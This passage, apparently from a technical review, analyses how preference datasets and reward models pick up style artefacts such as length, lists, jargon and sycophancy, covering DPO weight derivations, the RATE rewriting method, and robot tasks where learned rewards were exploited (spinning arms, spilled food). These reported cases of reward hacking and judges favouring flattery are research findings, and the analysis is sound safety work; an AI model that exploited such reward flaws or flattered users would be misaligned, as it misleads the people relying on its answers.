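The researchers then measured how much information the difference in length between two responses gives about which one was preferred, using two datasets. SHP consists of Reddit comments, and a comment counts as preferred if it received more upvotes than another that was posted no earlier. HH-helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Length provided 0.066 bits in SHP and 0.037 in HH-helpful, as much as a simple rule that is right in about 65% and 61% of pairs, respectively.

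All the text in SHP gave T5-base only 0.117 bits of information, as much as a rule that is right 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated the shorter comment until both were equally long, the figure fell to 0.031 bits. Some of that drop may have occurred because the repeated text was unnatural, but length clearly accounts for much of what T5-base could learn from this dataset. A stronger model would probably learn more from the content, which would reduce length's share.

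Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length artefact is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data, but with one dataset of each kind, the evidence is at most suggestive. Reddit comments may also vary more in length than two responses from a language model, which would make length more informative even if both groups of judges had the same taste. Long comments may also have received more upvotes because they were more useful, and the measure can't detect this.

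Their results for rare words support repeating an audit for each topic. Word rarity provided 0.006 bits of information across SHP as a whole, below the researchers' threshold of 0.01, but it passed the threshold in some forums that require specialist knowledge, including askscience.

### Comparing pairs of equal quality

An independent measure of quality can help show whether longer responses win because they are better. Suppose experts who haven't seen the labels score both responses in 10,000 pairs for correctness and usefulness. The numbers in this table are invented.

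| Experts' scores | Pairs | Longer response wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response scores higher | 6,000 | 4,680 | 78% |
| Equal scores | 3,000 | 1,560 | 52% |
| Shorter response scores higher | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 6,500 | 65% |

The longer response wins 65% of all pairs but only 52% of those with equal scores. With 3,000 such pairs, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the remaining effect of length could be close to zero. This suggests that annotators mostly chose better responses, which happened to be longer. If so, the correlation comes mainly from how the responses were sampled, with little annotator bias, but a reward model could still learn to use length.

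Random error in the scores could account for the last two percentage points. Suppose the experts missed a real difference in 300 of the 3,000 tied pairs, and the longer response was better in six out of seven of those, the same proportion as in the pairs where they did see a difference. If annotators have no bias and identify the better response about three times in four, the longer response will win 52% of the tied pairs.

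A systematic error in the quality scores could instead hide a real bias. If the experts also overrate long responses, the longer response in some equally scored pairs is actually worse. Unbiased annotators would then choose the longer response less than half the time, so a rate of 52% would mean the annotators favour length. This risk is greater when a language model assigns the quality scores, since three of the four judges in Hou and colleagues' study clearly preferred longer responses in SciArena.

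The 52% could also be an average of opposite effects. Annotators might choose the longer of two equally good responses 62% of the time on one half of the prompts and 42% on the other. If enough matched pairs remain, a developer can check this by splitting them by prompt and annotator. Even then, the comparison can be interpreted causally only if the conditions in the previous section hold, and matching on quality doesn't guarantee that they do.

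Finally, a response's score may be higher because of content that the extra length made room for, such as a worked example. Matching on the scores removes any effect that length has through that content. This is appropriate if a developer wants to know whether annotators like extra words for their own sake. If the developer wants to know how lengthening responses changes annotators' choices, it is over-adjustment, because it removes part of that effect.

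### When better answers are almost always longer

Matching also needs pairs in which the better response isn't also the longer one, and some datasets have almost none. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an indemnity clause or analysing a court order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the work, with instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and analytical depth. Each pair therefore had an intended order of quality that didn't depend on the lawyers' choices.

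The lawyers chose the response of higher intended quality in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. But across all 1,530, the response of higher intended quality was also the longer one 99.3% of the time and the shorter one in only about 11 comparisons, so a regression on the original data could hardly have separated the effect of length from that of quality.

The researchers therefore reversed the length difference. They kept the excellent response from each pair and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent response by about as many words as the original had been shorter. If the excellent response had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, having already seen the originals. The excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

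To divide the original advantage into two parts, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. With $L$ for the part associated with length and $Q$ for the rest,

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = 0.133$, which leaves $Q = 0.070$. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

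The two thirds may not all be bias. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work often covers exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes space. The longer versions of the weaker responses may have contained useful analysis that the originals lacked, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer some of them. A developer who subtracted the whole length component from the lawyers' preferences would then remove the value of that analysis along with any bias.

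The original comparisons also show how a regression can miss a length effect. The higher-quality response won 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest word-count gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. A regression on gap size would have found little, yet reversing which response was longer changed the result substantially. The lawyers may have responded to which response was longer but paid little attention to the size of the gap. A developer can account for this by adding a yes-or-no term for which response is longer.

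## Working out what the training loss will learn from style

A model trained on a dataset where longer responses win 65% of the pairs may not learn to reward length. Whether it does depends on what else it can use to predict the labels. If quality explains the wins and the model can detect quality, length doesn't improve its predictions. Moya and colleagues worked out what a model learns from the training loss in the log-linear case, where DPO is logistic regression on feature differences. Their results also cover linear reward models, for which $\beta = 1$.

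### The first step and the final weights

Let $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the change that training makes to the weights, and let $\Delta\phi$ again be the winner's features minus the loser's. Averaged over the dataset, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta\phi], \qquad w = 1 - \sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi).$$

Pairs that the model already predicts confidently have a small $w$ and contribute little to the gradient. Before training, $w$ is one half for every pair, so the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$ is the winners' average lead on each feature. If winners are longer on average, the first step raises the weight on length, regardless of why they are longer.

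Later steps can undo this. To find where training settles, Moya and colleagues assume that the predicted log odds $z = \beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ stay small and replace the sigmoid with a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 as long as $z$ lies between −1 and 1. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

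$\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix. Its diagonal entries are the average squared differences on each feature, and the other entries measure how far differences on two features go together. The gradient is zero when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^{\star} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

With one quality feature, $c$, and one style feature, $s$, solving these two equations for the style weight gives

$$\tilde\theta_s^{\star} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

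The denominator is positive unless the two features always change in the same proportion.

### Mean bias and leakage

A model can acquire a style weight through either of the two terms in the numerator. Moya and colleagues call the $\mu_s$ term mean spurious bias, which is present when winners have more of the style feature on average. They call the $\Sigma_{cs}$ term correlation leakage, and describe it as weight meant for quality leaking into style because the two are correlated.

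Despite its name, the leakage term subtracts from the style weight when length and quality are positively correlated and winners are better on average. It is the correction that any regression makes for the part of the winners' lead in length that quality already explains. In the table, differences in quality and length both have a mean square of 1, $\Sigma_{cs}$ is 0.6, and winners lead by 0.2 on quality. The weights are multiplied by $\beta$ to put them in units of log odds.

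| Winners' average lead on length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.63 | −0.38 |

In the last row, the model learns to penalise length even though winners are no longer than losers on average. This is reasonable because better responses tend to be longer in these data, so if winners are better without being longer, something must be counting against length. Leakage without mean bias therefore tends to produce a model that favours short answers, whereas people usually complain that chatbots' answers are too long.

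In the first row, the two terms are equal and the length weight is zero. This is an exception under Moya and colleagues' main theorem. If $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero, the style weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that only a vanishingly small share of all possible values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ makes it zero.

### When the two terms cancel

The theorem treats $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as if they could take any values independently of each other. In preference data they can't, because the same labels that decide who wins also determine $\mu$. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about quality. Let $D$ be the first response's features minus the second's, before anyone has chosen between them, and let $a$ be the weight that annotators give to the difference in quality, $D_c$. They choose the first response with probability $\sigma(aD_c)$. The winner-minus-loser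 difference is then $D$ if the first response wins and $-D$ if it loses, so

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[(2\sigma(aD_c) - 1)\,D\big] \approx \frac{a}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[D_c D].$$

Reversing the sign of $D$ doesn't change the products in $\Sigma$. This gives $\mu_c \approx \tfrac{a}{2}\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\mu_s \approx \tfrac{a}{2}\Sigma_{cs}$, and the numerator of the style weight becomes

$$\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c \approx \frac{a}{2}\big(\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{cs} - \Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{cc}\big) = 0.$$

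The straight-line approximation isn't essential. For a pair with difference $D$, averaging the exact gradient over the two possible labels gives

$$-\beta\,\big[\sigma(aD_c) - \sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top D)\big]\,D.$$

This is zero for every pair when the quality weight is $a/\beta$ and the style weight is zero. The loss is convex and has only one minimum if $\Sigma$ is invertible, so training ends at these weights if it runs long enough on enough data. The strength of the correlation between style and quality doesn't change them, provided the correlation isn't perfect. In the table's first row, $a$ is 0.4.

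This exception matters because, if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the features describe quality fully, the theorem's conclusion fails under Moya and colleagues' own invariance assumption. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a less technical account of the same work, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) suggest that DPO and reward modelling make AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even when the preference data are unlimited and not misspecified. That claim is too broad, because it requires some further fault in the model or the data, although such faults are common.

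Because $\tilde\theta_s$ measures the change that training makes, a policy that favoured long answers before DPO will still favour them afterwards if $\tilde\theta_s$ is zero.

### How the experiments made style predictive

Most of the simulations with linear models include one of these further faults. In the main set-up, Moya and colleagues generated labels from the full difference in features, including style. These simulated annotators reward style, which violates the invariance assumption, so a correct fit should give a nonzero style weight.

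They also ran gradient descent on three kinds of simulated data, each with 10,000 pairs, five quality features and five style features. The first drew the winner-minus-loser differences directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, so it had no annotator and nothing to link $\mu$ with $\Sigma$. The second had annotators who rewarded both quality and style. Only the third had both correlated features and annotators who judged quality alone, the case where the terms should cancel. In that case, the style weights overshot the predicted values, then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 steps.

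Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to log odds that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation. Unfinished training would also produce this pattern, because the cancellation determines only the final weights. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.6, the linearised equations give the weights throughout training. At first, the length weight rises by 0.6 for every 1 that the quality weight rises. The length weight peaks at 24% of the annotators' weight on quality, when the quality weight is 61% of the way to its final value, and then decays to zero. Stopping training early can therefore leave the model with a style weight that it wouldn't have had at the end of training.

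Another simulation is harder to reconcile with the cancellation. According to its listed settings, the labels depend only on quality, and style and quality have a correlation of 0.75. But when the researchers reversed the sign of the style features at test time, accuracy levelled off just below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. A linear model given every quality feature shouldn't perform this badly if style is related to the labels only through quality. The simulated style features probably carried some extra information about the labels.

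### What breaks the cancellation

A real dataset can differ from the ideal case in at least five ways. The last column shows whether more pairs from the same source would remove the style weight.

| Fault | Example | Does more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators reward style | They choose a padded copy over the original | No |
| The model can't read quality, or reads it with error | It can't tell which proof is valid | Only if the extra data teach it to read quality better |
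| The model combines features in the wrong way | It adds up effects that depend on the prompt | No |
| Overlap is missing | The more complete response is always the longer one | No |
| The data are few, or training favours easy features | A large model fits 1,000 pairs perfectly | Yes, though possibly slowly |

A reward model with the wrong functional form can put a large weight on style. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ in quality by either 1 or 2 points, and annotators pick the better one 55% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 2. The two responses have the same length when the gap is 1, and the better one is longer by one unit when the gap is 2. The required log odds are 0.2 and 2.9. A linear model can't produce both from quality alone, since doubling the gap only doubles the log odds. It fits both rates by giving quality a weight of 0.2 and length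 a weight of 2.5. Length gets this weight even though no annotator cared about it, because the better response is longer only in the pairs where annotators could more easily see the difference in quality.

The appendix on reward models contains an example of missing overlap. In the comparisons that Moya and colleagues sampled for it, the style feature and one particular quality feature always change together and by the same amount. The true weights are 0.1 on that quality feature and 0 on style, but the labels can determine only the sum of the two. Gradient descent from zero updates both weights equally at every step, so each ends at 0.05. The formula for the style weight doesn't apply here because $\Sigma$ isn't invertible.

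*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies ordinary classification and finds that a model can rely on a shortcut even when a stable feature fully determines the label. Without label noise, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up weights that classify every example correctly always lowers it. Gradient descent then tends toward the max-margin solution, which keeps the hardest training example as far from the decision boundary as possible. The paper proves that, in a simple linear task, a model trained this way depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. In the same task, models that give every example the same margin depend only on the stable feature.

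Preference labels are usually noisy, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. It is most relevant when annotators nearly always agree, or when a model has enough parameters to fit every label in its training set, including the mistaken ones.

### When the model reads quality imperfectly

The most common fault is probably that a language model measures quality imperfectly. It can measure the length of a response almost exactly, but it may misjudge whether the reasoning is sound.

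Suppose that differences in quality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that annotators judge quality alone. The model sees length exactly but sees quality only as a signal with added noise of variance 1. The weights that best predict quality, $b_q$ on the signal and $b_\ell$ on length, solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_q \\ b_\ell \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

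The matrix holds the variances and covariance of the model's inputs, including the noise, and the right side holds the inputs' covariances with true quality. The solution gives a weight of 0.39 to the quality signal and 0.37 to length. Without noise, the 2 in the matrix becomes a 1, and the weights are 1 on quality and 0 on length. The linearised DPO optimum is the same solution with both weights multiplied by $a/\beta$.

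For a correlation $\rho$ and noise variance $v$, the length weight is $\rho v/(1-\rho^2)$ times the weight on the quality signal. The length weight grows with the noise and is zero only if there is no noise or no correlation. In the next table, the correlation stays at 0.6 and the distributions are assumed to be normal. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the truly better response gets the higher score.

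| Noise variance | Weight on quality signal | Weight on length | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation | Accuracy of the quality signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 90.5% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 78.5% | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 73.4% | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With a noise variance of 1, using length raises accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on data like the training data and lowers it by 14.3 points when the correlation reverses. With a variance of 4, the model does worse than guessing on reversed pairs. In both cases, the model's weights are the best ones for the training distribution, and a developer who tuned the model on held-out pairs would choose them.

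Noise also varies between prompts. A reward model may estimate quality accurately for everyday questions and poorly for advanced mathematics. If it can vary its weights by topic, the calculation predicts that it will rely most on length where its estimates of quality are least accurate. The result also fits *WorldPM*'s observation that larger preference models trained on more data relied less on style. Such models should estimate quality more accurately, which would explain the observation, but the study didn't test this explanation.

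### When annotators reward length themselves

Now suppose that the model measures quality perfectly, but annotators give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, in units of log odds. They choose the first response with probability $\sigma(D_c + 0.3D_s)$. The exact gradient is zero when the model's weights are also 1 and 0.3, so with unlimited data, training reproduces the annotators' bias exactly. If two responses are equally good but one is longer by one unit, the model predicts that the longer one wins 57% of the time, which is how often annotators choose it.

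A length weight of 0.37 from the model's noisy measure of quality would look much the same in the trained model as one of 0.3 from biased labels. But a better base model would shrink the first and not the second. The two effects also add together. If annotators give length a weight of 0.3 and the model's quality signal has a noise variance of 1, the best linear weights are 0.39 on that signal and 0.67 on length.

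The remedy also depends on whether the annotators are biased. If their labels are sound, the developer can look for a model that judges content better, or collect pairs in which length and quality conflict. If the annotators are biased, both steps would only help the model reproduce the bias more accurately, so the developer needs different labels or a training method that overrides the existing ones.

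### What more data can fix

Moya and colleagues divide the error in use into two parts. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training pairs and $Q$ the distribution that the model meets in use. $J_Q(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood on $Q$, $\theta_Q^\star$ the best weights for $Q$, $\theta_P$ the weights that training on unlimited data from $P$ would reach, and $\hat\theta$ the weights that it reaches with $n$ pairs. The shortfall is

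$$J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_P) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The estimation part comes from having a limited sample. For large samples, their bound on it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small contribution from regularisation, so four times as many pairs halve it. The shift part doesn't contain $n$ at all. If quality behaves the same way in use as in training, the first-order change in the objective between $P$ and $Q$ is

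$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big),$$

which is the style weight multiplied by the change in winners' average lead on style. If the correlation is the same in use as in training, a style weight does no harm by this measure. If style becomes unrelated to winning, the model loses the help it was getting and its style weight adds noise to the scores. If the relationship reverses, the style weight counts against the better response as much as it used to count in its favour.

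Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection can themselves cause such a shift, as in the earlier example of a policy that learns to pad both good and bad answers.

In a summary for a general audience on the paper's conference page, Moya and colleagues say that more training data don't fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision also changes. This is correct when the style weight at $\theta_P$ isn't zero. When the two terms cancel, $\theta_P$ has no style weight, and any that appears in a small sample is estimation error, which more data will remove. A developer can check which case applies by training on nested subsets of, say, 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs and measuring the style weight each time. If the weight keeps shrinking, the limited sample is probably the cause, but if it levels off, the labels, the mix of pairs or the model needs to change.

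Moya and colleagues ran a test of this kind with small neural networks. They gave each simulated response a quality score, ten noisy measures of quality, ten style features and one shortcut feature, all related to quality. A fixed random network then scrambled these inputs, so the reward model had to learn its own features. Quality alone determined the labels. When they reversed the relationship between style and quality at test time, accuracy was about 25% and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Adding pairs of nearly equal quality with random labels, a remedy that a later section covers, raised accuracy to about 70%.

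The plateau doesn't contradict the cancellation, because the model had no direct access to quality. The noise in each quality measure had a variance of 1, so averaging all ten leaves a variance of 0.1. The listed settings suggest that the shortcut was six times the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If so, estimating quality from the shortcut gave an error variance about 160 times smaller than averaging the quality measures did, and even an ideal learner would have relied on the shortcut, though it was spurious. Real style features are much less informative about quality, so this test shows that a plateau can occur but gives little indication of how low it would be in practice.

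### Early evidence from robots

Tien and colleagues found several of these faults in 2022, by varying one condition at a time in the simulated control tasks described earlier.

In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the robot arm's distance from the target and the force it used. The reward model also received joint angles and speeds. High speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the trained robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's behaviour, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it did. Removing them also slightly improved accuracy on held-out pairs, so the training data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant, but not enough for the reward model to ignore them.

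A variation on the feeding task removed information about the food from the reward model's input, even though the true reward depends partly on whether food stays on the spoon. With that information, the resulting policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without it, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth while spilling the food. The reward model had given too much weight to distance and some weight to irrelevant joint movements. The policy itself didn't need the food information, since one trained on the true reward without it succeeded 99.0% of the time.

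The scratching task shows how hard it can be to learn the right combination of features. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement from the previous point of contact and limited force. The reward model had all this information, but it didn't learn the rule even with more pairs or a larger network. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added one input recording whether the scratch had succeeded. Correctness in a long written argument may be similarly hard to learn, since it depends on many details that matter only in combination.

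Tien and colleagues added several kinds of noise to the labels, such as reversing 10% of them at random, and found that more data sometimes went with worse results. Some reward models reached 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs but produced worse policies than models that were trained on fewer pairs and reached 98.5%. The networks were small, and the researchers averaged their main results over only three runs, so the exact ordering may not be reliable. Still, neither the number of pairs nor the validation accuracy predicted how the robot would behave.

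### Comparing DPO with other training methods

The derivation applies to losses that compare pairs, and a different kind of loss might learn less from style. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate only the chosen responses. DPO uses both the chosen and the rejected responses. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from responses marked individually as good or bad.

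They applied each method to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using nine datasets with artificial patterns. In one mathematics dataset, the words "the", "number" or "in" appeared in every correct solution but no wrong ones. In another, every correct answer was between 1 and 5. Each dataset came in two versions, with the pattern in 10% or 90% of its pairs, for a total of 162 trained models.

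| Task | Best method | Effect of raising the pattern from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | DPO and KTO | Little change, and sometimes a slight rise in accuracy |
| Questions about a document | SFT, often 0.40–0.48 against 0.30–0.34 | Large drop when every chosen answer was "no answer", mixed results otherwise |
| Following constraints on wording | No clear winner | Drop in most cases for one dataset, very low accuracy throughout for the other two |

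Preference methods were therefore sometimes the more robust choice, though differences in accuracy alone don't measure robustness. DPO and KTO already led in mathematics at 10%, so they may have taught arithmetic better. The change in accuracy from 10% to 90% is more informative. Shuieh and colleagues report that the preference methods held up better in mathematics by this measure, while SFT's accuracy fell more sharply on document questions despite its higher scores. They suggest that imitating whole answers helps a model attend to the document, but they didn't test this.

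The results also don't show that models trained with DPO failed to learn the artificial patterns. The evaluation scored whether answers were correct, so a model could learn both the arithmetic and the pattern, put an unnecessary "number" in every correct solution, and lose no accuracy. Accuracy falls only when following the pattern prevents a correct answer, as when a model has learned to reply "no answer" to everything. A developer who repeats this comparison should also count how often each model's responses contain the pattern.

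## Testing a trained reward model with edited responses

The calculations in the previous section predict how much weight a reward model will put on style, and a developer can measure that weight once the model is trained. Scoring many responses and checking whether longer ones get higher scores can mislead in both directions. Suppose quality and length, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.6. A reward model that scores quality perfectly and ignores length will produce scores that also correlate with length at 0.6. Another model might score each response as its quality minus 0.6 times its length. This model penalises length, but its scores have no correlation with length, because the higher quality of longer responses offsets the penalty.

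A counterfactual edit avoids both errors. The developer makes a response longer, keeps everything else the same and scores both versions. If the edit really changed nothing else, length must account for any difference in score. Averaged over many responses, the effect of a feature is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))\big],$$

where $y(1)$ is a response with the feature and $y(0)$ is the same response without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that this average depends on the responses the developer starts from, since adding lists to plain answers may change scores by a different amount than removing lists from answers that have them. A developer who worries that a policy will learn to add lists should start from plain answers.

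### Rewriting twice

Editing thousands of responses by hand is expensive, so developers usually ask a language model to do it. But the model also changes things it wasn't asked to change. In one test, Reber and colleagues took film reviews, misspelled some of the words and asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review started with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began "Great to see" and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. The typos caused the 2-point difference, but someone comparing only these two versions could attribute it to the opening vowel.

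RATE, the procedure that Reber and colleagues propose, removes this error with a second rewrite:

1. Ask the rewriter to add the feature to the original response.
2. Ask it to remove the feature from the result.
3. Subtract the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first, and ignore the original's score.
4. Average the differences over many responses.

If the original already has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. In the film review, the second rewrite began "It was great", with correct spelling, and also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites is correctly zero.

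The researchers repeated this on many reviews, adding typos only to those that started with a vowel and increasing the share of words with typos. The estimates from raw averages and single rewrites drifted further from zero as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The correction also matters for real reward models. Reber and colleagues found much larger effects of length with raw averages than with RATE in the models they tested, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such averages. One of the models was built to fix several biases in another, including length bias. Measured with RATE, it improved less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

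### What the cancellation assumes

RATE needs the rewriter to leave the same traces, on average, whether it is adding the feature or removing it. It also needs the reward model to score those traces separately from the feature. Let $w$ be 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, let $z$ stand for everything the rewriter leaves alone, and let $\xi$ stand for everything it may disturb, such as spelling. If the score is a sum,

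$$r = a(w,z) + b(\xi),$$

then the first rewrite scores $a(1,z) + \mathbb{E}[b(\xi)]$ on average and the second scores $a(0,z) + \mathbb{E}[b(\xi)]$. The traces drop out of the difference and leave $a(1,z) - a(0,z)$. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions and stress that the conditions are sufficient, not necessary.

Neither condition can be assumed to hold. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), language-model judges rated direct rewrites about 9.4 out of 10 for adding a feature but 8.0 to 8.4 for removing one. If the rewriter leaves a fifth of the feature in place, and the reward model's score rises in proportion to the feature, RATE will underestimate the effect by a fifth. *RewardExplainer*'s own method, which guides the rewriter with evidence, was rated above 9 for both adding and removing features.

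*HARVE* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the effects of separate features add up. Its experiments altered the internals of reward models instead of the text. Removing only a style component, or only the other components associated with reward hacking, helped just a little. Removing them together raised the rate at which the models preferred the intended response by an average of 16.67 percentage points. This evidence is indirect because the text wasn't edited, but it suggests that editing one feature at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination, such as bold text that raises the score only inside a list.

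A developer can check whether the traces cancel by repeating the typo experiment with their own features, varying how strongly the target feature correlates with another feature in the sample. If the traces cancel, the RATE estimate should stay the same.

### Comparing reward models with people on the same edits

A change in a reward model's score after an edit is appropriate if people respond to the edit in the same way and the model is meant to match their considered choice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore compared how reward models and people judged the same edited pairs. It covers five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which it defines as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

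The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research and generated 22 more. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote it again to produce the base version, as in RATE.

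Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed expertise. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. They also used the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges.

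Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the edited response in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model picks the edited response, and the ideal value is the human rate, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. (The word usually refers to predicted probabilities that don't match observed frequencies, which is a different problem.)

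The table gives results averaged over the four reward models. The last column is calculated from the reported agreement rates, in which a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The 44% figure for length is an upper limit implied by the average over the five features.

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration | Pairs with a unanimous human vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
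| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% | 32% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% | 57% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% | 40.6% | 22% |

The reward models matched people most closely on structure. On these questions, they favoured lists about as much as people did. Zhang and colleagues' *From Lists to Emojis* similarly found that human evaluators and leading reward models both strongly favour lists. But two judges who each independently picked the structured response at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Much of the low miscalibration therefore comes from people and models both choosing structure nearly every time, so it is weak evidence of whether the models recognise the questions where a list is unwelcome.

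The models did worse on jargon than the skews alone suggest. If their choices were unrelated to people's, rates of 47.5% and 20.9% would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs. The observed figure is above 50%, so the models were no better than chance at identifying where people would accept jargon. For sycophancy, the models and people chose agreeable responses at similar rates but often in different pairs, so comparing the skews alone would understate their disagreement.

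The three language-model judges chose the more agreeable response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed greatly from people's. A developer who replaces human annotators with such judges could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the reward models in this test didn't have.

### Too few human judgements

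For length and sycophancy, the three people judging each pair barely agreed. If each had chosen between the two responses by tossing a coin, all three would have agreed on 25% of pairs. They actually agreed on 16% for length and 22% for sycophancy. The option to call a tie makes the exact chance level a little lower, but the majority votes clearly contain a lot of noise. If the human labels were pure noise, even a perfect reward model would have a miscalibration of 50%, so the 40.6% for sycophancy isn't good evidence of a fault in the model.

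Skew is less fragile because it doesn't require people to agree about particular pairs. After the researchers excluded ties and split votes, 85 to 98 pairs remained per feature. With that many pairs, the margin of error on the human rate for length is about 10 percentage points, well below the 26-point gap between people and models. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 340 pairs. More judgements per pair would help with miscalibration, and a developer needs them when human agreement is close to chance.

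High agreement can also be misleading. The three people were unanimous most often about vagueness, but they were the researchers, who knew what the study was about and shared an idea of what a vague answer looks like.

### Did the models exaggerate a human preference?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also reports how strongly the amount of each feature correlates with the choices made by people and by a reward model. The mean correlation over the five features is −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. For length alone, the correlations are −0.09 and +0.67. The paper concludes that training magnifies subtle artefacts in the data into misaligned preferences.

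These correlations come from the edited pairs, so they don't describe the data that the reward models learned from. The researchers separately examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs. For each feature, the table shows how often only one response had it or one had more of it, and how often that response was preferred.

| Feature | Share of pairs that differ | Win rate of the response with the feature |
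|---|---|---|
| Structure | 26.4% | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 30.9% | 54.4% |
| Length | 96.2% | 46.4% |
| Sycophancy | 5.7% | 47.4% |
| Vagueness | 47.9% | 4.4% |

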